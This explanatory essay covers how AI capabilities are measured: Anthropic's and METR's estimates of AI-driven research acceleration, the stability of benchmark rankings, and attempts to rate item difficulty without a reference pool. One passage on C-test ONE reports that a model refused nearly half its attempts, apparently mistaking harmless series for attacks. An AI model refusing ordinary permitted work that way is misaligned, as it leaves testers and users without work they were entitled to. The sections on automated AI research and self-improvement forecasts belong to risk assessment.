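Anthropic refitted the index 100 times with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and also tried removing whole groups of benchmarks and models. The ratio held up reasonably well. It also recalculated the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it comes out. Anthropic still names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could reflect the model's strengths more or less. Dropping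 a random fifth of the company's own benchmarks can't show what would happen with another company's benchmarks.

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up, but concluded that AI had not caused a twofold acceleration. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the models of the time had not helped much. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and the hardest to show the public, since the details are secret. It also argued that the slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so earlier models would have caused any acceleration, and the effect of Mythos Preview would appear only in its successors.

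Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power, and the company put the overall effect on progress below a factor of two. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If progress rises as a power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30%. Early reports that the model had made major discoveries alone also proved overstated on closer inspection, sometimes because it had carried out a person's plan.

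These arguments are about causes, and none of them depends on the index. A ratio close to one could have helped settle the matter, but the ratio ranged from below two to above two, so the decision depended on interviews and estimates. Anthropic concluded that the model stayed below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### From April to November

The system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, placed it about 1.0 point above the line through Anthropic's earlier models and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the old trend and Opus 4.7 less than one month ahead. Since Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, it set no record and wasn't included in the ratio. Its place near the old line is only weak evidence that progress had returned to normal, because a company can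 release a model weaker than the best it can build.

By August, the published risk report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more tentative private version, which METR was allowed to read. That version gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

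No index of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, as METR's own figures show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's own figure, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was lower, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

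Adding other developers' models reduced the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. These explanations imply different rates of actual progress at Anthropic, and we can't tell from the index which is correct.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR relied on the AECI and other evidence, including interviews and staffing data. Outsiders can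 examine the index, but they have to take much of the rest on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the opening statement's limit to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further, writing that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, while allowing that the estimates could be wrong. Such a forecast needs the present pace to continue and a reason to think the remaining distance is short. The AECI doesn't identify a score at which AI can improve itself, so the slope alone can't give a date.

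## When rankings remain stable

Ranking models by their scores can require much weaker assumptions than measuring the speed of progress, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores and not on the size of the gaps between them. If a single ability determines each model's chance of success, and this chance rises with ability on every item, the better model has the higher expected score on any set of items.

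A model's expected score is the sum of its chances of answering each item correctly. If model A is more able than model B, A has a better chance on every item, so A's expected score is higher whichever items the tester picks. Weighting the items differently doesn't change this ranking, as long as every weight is positive.

The curves can differ in shape and slope as long as they all rise. On the ECI's curves, for example, a model at 150 leads one at 140 by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so its lead on any weighted average of the two is between 20 and 47 points. The choice of items affects the size of the lead but not which model is ahead. Rankings can therefore be stable without the equal slopes that Rasch's specific objectivity requires.

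The two models in the earlier example of math and coding don't meet the condition. No single ability could put one of them ahead in math and the other ahead in coding, so their order depends on the weights given to math and coding.

A faulty item can also break the condition. If the answer key is wrong, models that know the right answer are marked wrong, so success on that item falls as ability rises. A few such items in a long test only shrink the better model's lead, but a test made up of them would reverse the ranking.

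The condition applies to expected scores, so even when it holds, luck can reverse the order of the actual scores. Suppose A has a 60% chance of answering each item correctly and B has a 57% chance. On a test of 100 items, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and B scores higher roughly three times in ten. On 10,000 items, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, and B practically never scores higher.

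### Rankings that survived new pictures

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that models' rankings tend to stay stable on new data while their accuracy figures do not. Hardt, who co-wrote the earlier work on diversity and stability in benchmarks, therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

The best evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s, when researchers competed on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test by repeating the original procedure. They took 10,000 photos from the same website and a similar period, and hired the same kind of online workers to check the labels. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

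| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

PNASNet and NASNet had been only 0.4 points apart on the original photos, so their swap is not surprising.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new photos than the older ones did, and each point of lead on the old test became about 1.1 points on the new one. This was evidence against what many people had suspected, that years of competition on the same photos had produced models tuned to them, because the newest models would then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate photos, the original accuracies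 came back almost exactly. Small details of how people selected the pictures therefore affected a model's absolute accuracy, such as 83% on ImageNet, but mostly didn't change the order of the models.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested a much larger change. They built a dataset as big as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. It had 1,000 other categories, and software chose the pictures from the web by their captions, without anyone checking the labels. They then trained nine well-known model designs from 2012 to 2022 from scratch on the new pictures. They fixed in advance how much tuning each design would get, to avoid steering the results toward the ranking they already knew from ImageNet.

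The nine designs ranked in the same order on the new dataset as on ImageNet. A random ordering would match ImageNet's once in 362,880 tries on average. Accuracy ranged from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on the new dataset, so the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as the worst on both.

These nine designs were milestones from a decade of work, and most of their scores were far apart, so the result is weaker evidence about close competitors. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of tiny pictures, the error margins of most of the best ones overlapped. They also cite earlier work in which ImageNet rankings did not fully carry over to some small, older datasets.

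### Giving every model the same preparation

Hardt does not claim the same stability for today's language models. The ImageNet competitors all learned from the same pictures, but companies train language models on different and often secret data. A weaker model may lead on a test because its training included more questions of that kind.

Hardt also makes an exception for benchmarks that combine many tasks, because Zhang and Hardt found that the more diverse ones were less stable. None of the 18 they examined balanced diversity and stability better than a linear trade-off between a benchmark that repeats one task and one whose tasks rank the models at random. The lower stability of diverse benchmarks fits the condition above, since tasks that rank models differently must depend on more than one ability, unless the differences are due to chance.

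Training every model for the test can reduce the problem of unequal preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt did this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). For each benchmark, they gave every model a short round of additional training (fine-tuning) on the same practice questions, then tested it on other questions. This produced 1,464 trained versions, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

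The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, two benchmarks with a tau of 0.52 put 24% of the pairs of models in opposite orders, and two with a tau of 0.76 do so for 12%. The largest outlier had been NQ-Open, a test of factual questions. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

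After the extra training, the scores also came closer to depending on a single ability. One underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation, up from 70% in the ordinary scores. Among the Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the extra training did not create this agreement by making all the models alike. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary text before the extra training. For base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, ranking by this measure gave nearly the same order as the benchmarks did after the extra training, with an average tau of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, so the evidence is weaker for the kind of model most people use.

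The method measures a model's potential, meaning how well it does after preparation for a particular task. This suits a hospital that plans to train a model on its own records, but someone who will use a chatbot without further training needs the ordinary score. If a company has trained its model heavily on mathematics, the model really is more useful for mathematics, and preparing all models equally hides part of that advantage. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

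They tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the benchmarks were multiple-choice. They also left out six benchmarks on which the extra training went wrong, for example because it failed to improve more than a fifth of the models. That choice was sensible for their purpose, but it may have made the remaining benchmarks agree more closely than randomly selected ones would. Outsiders can't apply the method to many of the leading models, because some companies don't make it easy to train them further.

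### Why the top of a leaderboard moves most

Without such preparation, a ranking can be sound overall but unreliable at the top. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The scores fitted best when the analysis gave each model one general ability and a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks, so the condition for a stable order only partly held. For example, training models to follow instructions was associated with a much higher ability specific to IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, but a lower one specific to MuSR, a reasoning benchmark.

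Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by general ability alone, using a statistical model that allowed for size, type of tuning and contributor. The new order had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the old one, where 1 would mean identical ranks. Kendall's tau was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six changed order. About 90% of the models in the original top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the original top 1%, a group of about 40, stayed in the top 1%. Of the models in the original bottom 1%, 64% stayed in that group.

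A model usually needs several advantages at once to reach the top of such a long list. These may include high general ability, tuning that happens to suit one of the six benchmarks, and some luck. Correcting for the last two lowers most leaders' scores slightly, and where many models have similar scores, a slight drop moves a model down many places. The old leaders were still good models, and the corrected top 1% is only an estimate. Another reasonable correction might have put different models in it.

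On leaderboards based on human preferences, the order can also change with the people who judge, but in *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), ordinary online workers and screened experts put six models in the same order. The study used 10,461 comparisons between the models' answers, each judged by two workers and two experts. In 2,885 comparisons, the workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these cases. The rankings still matched because most of the disagreements canceled out in the averages.

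That agreement owed a lot to the distances between the models. Replacing one group of judges with the other shifted the models' win rates by amounts with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. Two neighbors swap places if their shifts differ by more than the gap between them, and Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. On a normal curve, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and

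1.645 × 2.6 = 4.3

Two models whose win rates differ by less than about 4.3 points have at least a 5% chance of swapping places. At a gap of 2.2 points the chance is about 20%, and at 0.8 points it is 38%. For evenly matched models, 4.3 points of win rate correspond to about 30 Elo points.

Rankings change more often on larger leaderboards because there are more pairs of adjacent models and smaller gaps between their scores. Jha calculated the chance that changing judges would change at least one model's rank, assuming the models were evenly spread over the same range of about 20 points.

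| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbors | Chance that at least one moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

Ten models form nine neighboring pairs, each with about an 80% chance of keeping its order. The chance that all nine do is 0.8⁹, or 13%. A leaderboard can change somewhere and still be mostly right. If one neighboring pair out of 20 models swaps, the other 189 of the 190 possible pairs keep their order.

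Jha also resampled the real comparisons, again found a 28% chance of a change among the six models, and took the match as support for the table. But the real models were unevenly spaced, and the same formula gives the closest pair alone a 38% chance of swapping. The two calculations can't be measuring the same thing, so the match is weaker support than it seems. The 4.3 points also come from only six models and from human preferences, so they are not a margin of error for tests with right and wrong answers.

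### When more tasks don't help

A longer test makes scores depend less on which tasks happen to be included, but it can't remove every source of error. Leaderboards for AI agents are an example. An agent uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, and consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed about 30,000 attempts by 54 models with 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, and used a second collection of 13 benchmarks as a check.

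They defined a ranking's reliability as the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between the models. A reliability of 1 means that new tasks and scaffolds would not disturb the measured differences, and 0 means that those differences are all noise. In simplified form,

reliability = m / (m + s/number of scaffolds + t/number of tasks)

where m is the variation between models, s is the variation in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and t is the variation in how well they suit particular tasks.

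Suppose m and s are both 1 and t is 10. With two scaffolds and 50 tasks, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.2), or 0.59. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because the 0.5 from the scaffolds would remain. Keeping the 50 tasks but using six scaffolds would raise it to 0.73.

A scaffold that helps every model equally leaves their ranking unchanged, as does a task that is equally hard for every model. Only conditions that favor some models over others can change the ranking.

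On the nine benchmarks, rankings of complete agents, each a particular model with a particular scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models alone. These leaderboards are therefore much more trustworthy for a company choosing an agent to buy than for a researcher who wants to know which model is best regardless of scaffold.

An unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 web-browsing tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. These figures are rough, since most of the benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds, and Online-Mind2Web had only 13 models.

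Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helped much more. Hardy and colleagues estimated that this would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75. The complete set of tests cost more than $47,000, but using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144.

On average, the pooled ranking agreed more closely with four other agent benchmarks than a ranking by simple average score did (Kendall's tau of 0.79 versus 0.46). This is encouraging, although each comparison included only 6 to 20 models.

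Hardy and colleagues found that diverse benchmarks make rankings more reliable, whereas Zhang and Hardt found that diverse benchmarks are less stable. The two results are compatible because they concern different changes. Zhang and Hardt kept the same tasks and looked for the largest shift that an irrelevant change could cause. Hardy and colleagues estimated whether the ranking would carry over to new benchmarks. A ranking based on one narrow benchmark can therefore be very steady and still be a poor guide to performance on other work.

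Scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, as Hardt's thesis suggests. A safety rule that applies once a model reaches a particular score therefore needs more evidence than a ranking does.

### Checks a reader can make

The most useful check is to compare the gap between two models with its standard error. When both models answer the same questions, only those that exactly one of them gets right affect the gap. Suppose that, of 1,000 questions, 60 are answered correctly only by A and 40 only by B. A leads by 20 questions, or 2 percentage points. The standard error is roughly the square root of 60 + 40, or 10 questions, so the lead is two standard errors and probably real. If the counts were 210 and 190, A would still lead by 20 questions, but the standard error would be about √400 = 20 questions, as large as the lead, which could then easily be luck.

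Leaderboards seldom publish these counts. With only the two percentages, a reader can use a standard error for the difference of about 2.2 points for 1,000 questions, or about 7 points for 100. These estimates are usually too high if both models were tested on the same questions. They don't include the effect of using other judges or scaffolds.

The test conditions should also be the same, including the test version, scaffold, reasoning setting and tools. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives results with and without web search for a test of 899 questions from 261 academic fields.

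| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.9% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 50.3% |

The order is the same in both columns. But a reader who compared GPT-5.4's score with web search (50.3%) to Claude Opus 4.6's score without it (49.9%) would put GPT-5.4 ahead.

When an index combines many benchmarks, it helps to count how many of them both models were tested on. If model A's rating comes from five benchmarks and model B's from five others, their order depends entirely on other models that link the two groups and on the assumption that one ability explains all the results. If A and B share several benchmarks, a reader can compare them on those alone. If that comparison reverses their order, there is reason to doubt the index's ranking, although the shared benchmarks may simply favor one model.

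Readers can also check whether a lead remains when they leave out one benchmark at a time. Suppose A's leads over B on five benchmarks are +12, 0, −1, −1 and −2 points. A is ahead by 1.6 points on average, but B is ahead by 1 point if the first benchmark is left out.

Testers who have the individual answers can do the same with questions. When Jin and colleagues repeatedly kept a random half of their 899 questions, the leader stayed first in 94% of the draws. Kendall's tau for the top ten averaged 0.89, which means two or three of the 45 pairs changed order. When they kept 90% of the questions, the leader stayed first every time. Keeping half is more informative, because leaving out a random half typically moves a score about as much as luck in the original choice of questions could have, while leaving out a tenth moves it only a third as much. Jin and colleagues conclude that the test can't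 separate models less than about 2 points apart.

Jin and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five leading models answered wrongly, which may have lowered those five models' scores relative to the rest. Dropping random questions can't reveal such a bias, because every random half of the test would have it too. Measuring it would require questions chosen in another way.

Unlike a plain average, a win rate or fitted rating depends on which other models are in the pool, so it is worth checking whether the ranking holds when some are left out. A reader with the results for each task can remove the weakest models or extra versions of the same model, recalculate the win rates and see whether the leaders keep their order.

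## Attempts to measure ability without a reference pool

Fitted ratings depend on a pool because testers estimate each item's difficulty from the pool's results. If testers could work out difficulty from the item itself, they could measure one model without any others. They could also say how hard an item is before anyone has solved it.

### Difficulty as the length of a rule

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, usually counted in bits. A short program can produce the first thousand terms of the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 by starting at 2 and repeatedly doubling. A thousand random numbers have no program much shorter than one that lists them all.

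No method can find the shortest program in every case. In 1973 Leonid Levin proposed a related measure, Kt, that can be computed in principle because it also counts running time:

Kt = program length in bits + log₂(running time in steps)

Kt is the lowest total of program length in bits and the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, among all programs that produce the series. Suppose one program for the doubling series is 18 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps, while another is 20 bits long and runs for 32 steps. The logarithms are 10 and 5, so the totals are 28 and 25. If no other program is shorter than 18 bits or has a total below 25, the Kolmogorov complexity is 18 bits and Kt is 25.

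Kt describes how much work it takes to find the rule by trying programs. There are about a million programs of 20 bits (2²⁰), and running each for 32 steps takes 2²⁵ steps in total, or about 34 million. Each extra bit of Kt doubles that work.

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this idea in 1998 for the C-test, which asks test-takers to continue series of letters. They accepted a series only if every short rule that fitted it gave the same next letter. They would reject *a, b, b, c, c*, for example. The rule "the nth letter n times" continues it with *c*, but "one *a*, then every letter twice" is about as short and continues it with *d*.

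### C-test ONE

The 1998 test measured program length on a very simple imaginary computer that had no built-in knowledge of the world. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, October 2026) replaces that computer with a language model and calls the new version C-test ONE. The language model is the reference machine, which determines how long programs are and how long they take to run.

A program is now a hint in ordinary English. To run it, the tester gives the reference machine the hint and the start of a series, and the machine generates the continuation. The length of the hint depends on the probability the machine assigns to each of its words after it has processed the series. Less probable words add more length, and a word with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits. Running time is the number of tokens (pieces of words) the machine processes to reach its answer.

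One item interleaves Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, beginning *1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday*. Test-takers see 13 terms, including only four tastes, and the next term is the fifth taste, *umami*. The main reference machine, a small model called Qwen3-14B, went back to *sweet* without a hint but continued correctly with the hint "5 basic tastes". The hint adds 31.6 bits to the item's difficulty and the 1,184 tokens the machine used add 10.2 bits, for a total of 41.8 bits. The twelve models that took the test got no hints and answered this item correctly in 14 of 36 attempts. Their most common mistake was also to go back to *sweet*.

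C-test ONE can include items that no model has solved because each item is built from a known rule. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the rules and the series they produce, then looked for rival rules that fitted the visible terms but continued differently. The visible part was extended until every rival was longer than the true rule by more than the length an exception would add. The reference machine then had to produce the correct continuation from some hint. The hint allows a weak model to certify an item that much stronger models fail without one. Of 151 candidate items, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine.

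On those 51 items, difficulty in bits had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the twelve models' success, so the models mostly failed the items with high difficulty. Hernández-Orallo defined a model's ability as the difficulty at which its fitted curve crosses 50%. For the ten models that also have an ECI, this ability had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the ECI. The ECI comes from other tests and a fit to many models, so this is good evidence that the ability to continue series is related to performance on ordinary benchmarks. But ten models are too few to tell how closely, since the ordinary correlation was 0.87 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.97.

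These results support the general idea more than they support the theory behind Kt. Leaving out running time changed the correlation with success only from −0.79 to −0.78, and just counting the characters in each rule as Gemini first wrote it gave −0.68. The bit counts are also upper limits, since someone could always find a shorter hint. For the item about tastes, two hints that needed fewer bits were not tried.

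Results are least certain for the hardest items, which are also the most interesting. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, should succeed less than a third of the time on items above 190 bits. Only ten items lie between there and the top of the scale at 380 bits, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them in most of its attempts. On seven of the ten, each of the six strongest models failed most of its attempts.

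Some of those failures may have had nothing to do with ability. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer in 100 of its 213 attempts on a slightly larger set of items, possibly because its safety filters misclassified cryptic series as attacks. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another Anthropic model. That model supplied about two-fifths of the answers, so the ability listed for Fable 5.1 partly reflects the other model's ability.

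### What changes with the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity differs between any two general-purpose computers by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates from one to the other. This constant hardly matters for very long data, but on a test whose items range from about 8 to 380 bits, it could be larger than an item's difficulty.

Hernández-Orallo repeated the calculations with two other reference machines, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. The item about tastes rose from 41.8 to 74.9 bits with Qwen3-8B, which needed a longer hint, and Phi-4-reasoning could not certify it. Another item measured 12 bits with Qwen3-14B and 103 with Phi-4-reasoning, while a third measured 97 and 12 respectively. An item's difficulty in bits therefore means little without the name of the reference machine.

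The differences largely cancel out over many items. The table gives approximate abilities in bits, taken from the fitted curves.

| Model | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 239 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 143 | 205 | 142 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is 1.8 to 2.0 times Haiku's in every column. Across all twelve models, abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, and the lines relating abilities under different machines passed close to zero. Changing the machine was therefore much like changing units from inches to centimeters, as it should be on a ratio scale. The correlation with success was weaker with the other machines, at −0.53 for Qwen3-8B and −0.72 for Phi-4-reasoning.

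The ECI does not provide this, since its zero is arbitrary. But the three machines are all small models of the same kind, and two belong to the same family, so a very different machine might give different results. This scale's zero also depends on the reference machine. An item is close to zero bits if that machine, a small language model, can continue it without a hint. A ratio of 2 in bits does not mean twice the intelligence. Each bit doubles the search, so going from 80 to 160 bits multiplies the search by 2⁸⁰. By Lord's argument, a tester could just as well use the amount of search as the scale, and the same two abilities would then differ by a factor of about a trillion trillion.

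The test replaces the pool of test-takers with a model trained on human writing. How much each hint counts therefore reflects what people write about, mostly in English and in Western countries. Hernández-Orallo accepts this bias and suggests using other reference machines for other cultures. The reference machines can't fairly take the test, because it includes only items they solved with a hint.

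Every item in the test is a series. Hernández-Orallo calls this a limitation and proposes games as a next step. The correlation with the ECI was observed in models whose developers were not preparing them for this test. If a company trained a model on a million such series, the model's measured ability in bits could rise sharply without any improvement in its writing or programming.

### Reward in every computable environment

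A much broader definition avoids choosing a type of task at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's intelligence by how much reward it would collect in every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a chess opponent or a stock market. The formula is

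Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit in its description halves its weight. The sum runs over all computable environments.

The formula includes no other agent, and nobody has to select the items, because the set includes every computable environment. But the weights depend on the computer used to measure K. Suppose the only environments are X and Y. Agent A earns 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, while agent B earns 0.1 in X and 0.9 in Y. Which agent scores higher then depends on which environment gets more weight under the chosen computer.

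| | Length of X | Length of Y | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First computer | 2 bits | 6 bits | 0.227 | 0.039 |
| Second computer | 6 bits | 2 bits | 0.039 | 0.227 |

On the first computer, A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.1/64, or 0.227, nearly six times B's. On the second computer, where Y has a shorter description than X, B leads by the same margin.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to collect the most reward under these weights, and which therefore has the highest possible score. They proved that AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if the weights come from a different computer, and that any computable way of behaving, however foolish, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with weights from some computer.

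The choice of computer changes an environment's complexity by at most a constant, but this limit doesn't help here, because a difference of 20 bits in description length changes the environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contrasts AIXI with programs that only predict a sequence. Changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of mistakes for those programs, because they see the correct answer after each prediction. But an agent that starts out assuming an action is disastrous may never try it, and so never learn that the assumption was wrong.

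The thesis considers ruling out strange computers by requiring that a short program can translate between any allowed computer and a standard one, but objects that somebody must then choose the standard. Still, Leike and Hutter's result is a worst case that uses computers constructed to produce it, so it doesn't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real agents very differently. In a comparable case, Hernández-Orallo's three language models ranked the test-takers almost identically.

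There is also a more basic objection to the weights, which Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Weighting environments by simplicity has odd consequences. A hospital takes far more bits to describe than a game of noughts and crosses, so success there counts for almost nothing. Someone deciding whether an AI can work in a hospital would want the opposite weighting.

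Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence score exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) note that one can only get closer to it by using more and more computation, which makes a practical test hard to build. They estimated the score from a sample of environments, which required them to choose a particular reference machine.

### Rating what each task demands

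A tester can also measure difficulty by describing what a task requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, scoring guides with a description and examples for each level. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modeling other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual a task is and how long it takes. A separate figure is the chance that a guess would be wrong.

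Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. To make the levels comparable between rubrics, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb about how many people would succeed.

| Level | People who would succeed | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost everyone | elementary school |
| 2 | about 1 in 10 | middle school |
| 3 | about 1 in 100 | high school |
| 4 | about 1 in 1,000 | undergraduate |
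| 5 | about 1 in 10,000 | graduate |

One way to measure a model's ability on a scale is to keep only the test items that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, then fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. On natural science, Llama 3.1 405B had an accuracy of 62% and an ability of 4.3. If a tester repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. Testing other models would not change its ability either.

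Ability scores on these scales therefore don't depend on the pool of models, and they depend much less on the mix of questions than a percentage does. But the definition of the levels uses people as a reference group. Zhou and colleagues took the rule of thumb from education statistics and did not give the questions to a sample of people. The rule can't be very accurate. As an illustration, they suggest that the Sally–Anne test might be at level 4 for modeling minds. Passing requires understanding that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, although someone has moved it. Most five-year-olds pass, which is far more than the one person in a thousand that level 4 implies.

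The researchers also call their scales ratio scales, which would make level 4 twice as demanding as level 2. By their rule, about 100 times as many people succeed at level 2 as at level 4. Both descriptions can be correct, but the factor of two comes from the decision to count in powers of ten.

### A model as the judge of difficulty

Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which required almost 290,000 ratings. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 cases, with three people rating each case, and settled large disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers' final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good. The researchers' agreement with each other before the discussion was slightly lower, at 0.83.

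This shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as their authors do, but not that the ratings match the real difficulty for anyone. Zhou and colleagues say that there are no correct ratings to compare them with. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models they tested, and it helped to grade the answers and decide which questions to remove. A different rater could shift the levels and therefore the ability estimates, so a report on these scales should name both the rater and the version of the rubrics.

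Predictions provide better evidence. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's ratings alone whether the model would answer correctly. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but dropped to 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks and fell sharply on unfamiliar benchmarks. It needed 300 hours of training for each tested model, compared with four seconds for the program that used ratings.

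These results support the rubrics even if the levels are only roughly right, because ratings unrelated to difficulty could not predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks. They don't support the claim in Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary named after the rated collection, of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The 88% is probably GPT-4o's AUROC, which the 2025 paper gives as 0.88 for familiar tasks and 0.85 for unfamiliar ones. AUROC is not the share of predictions that were right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

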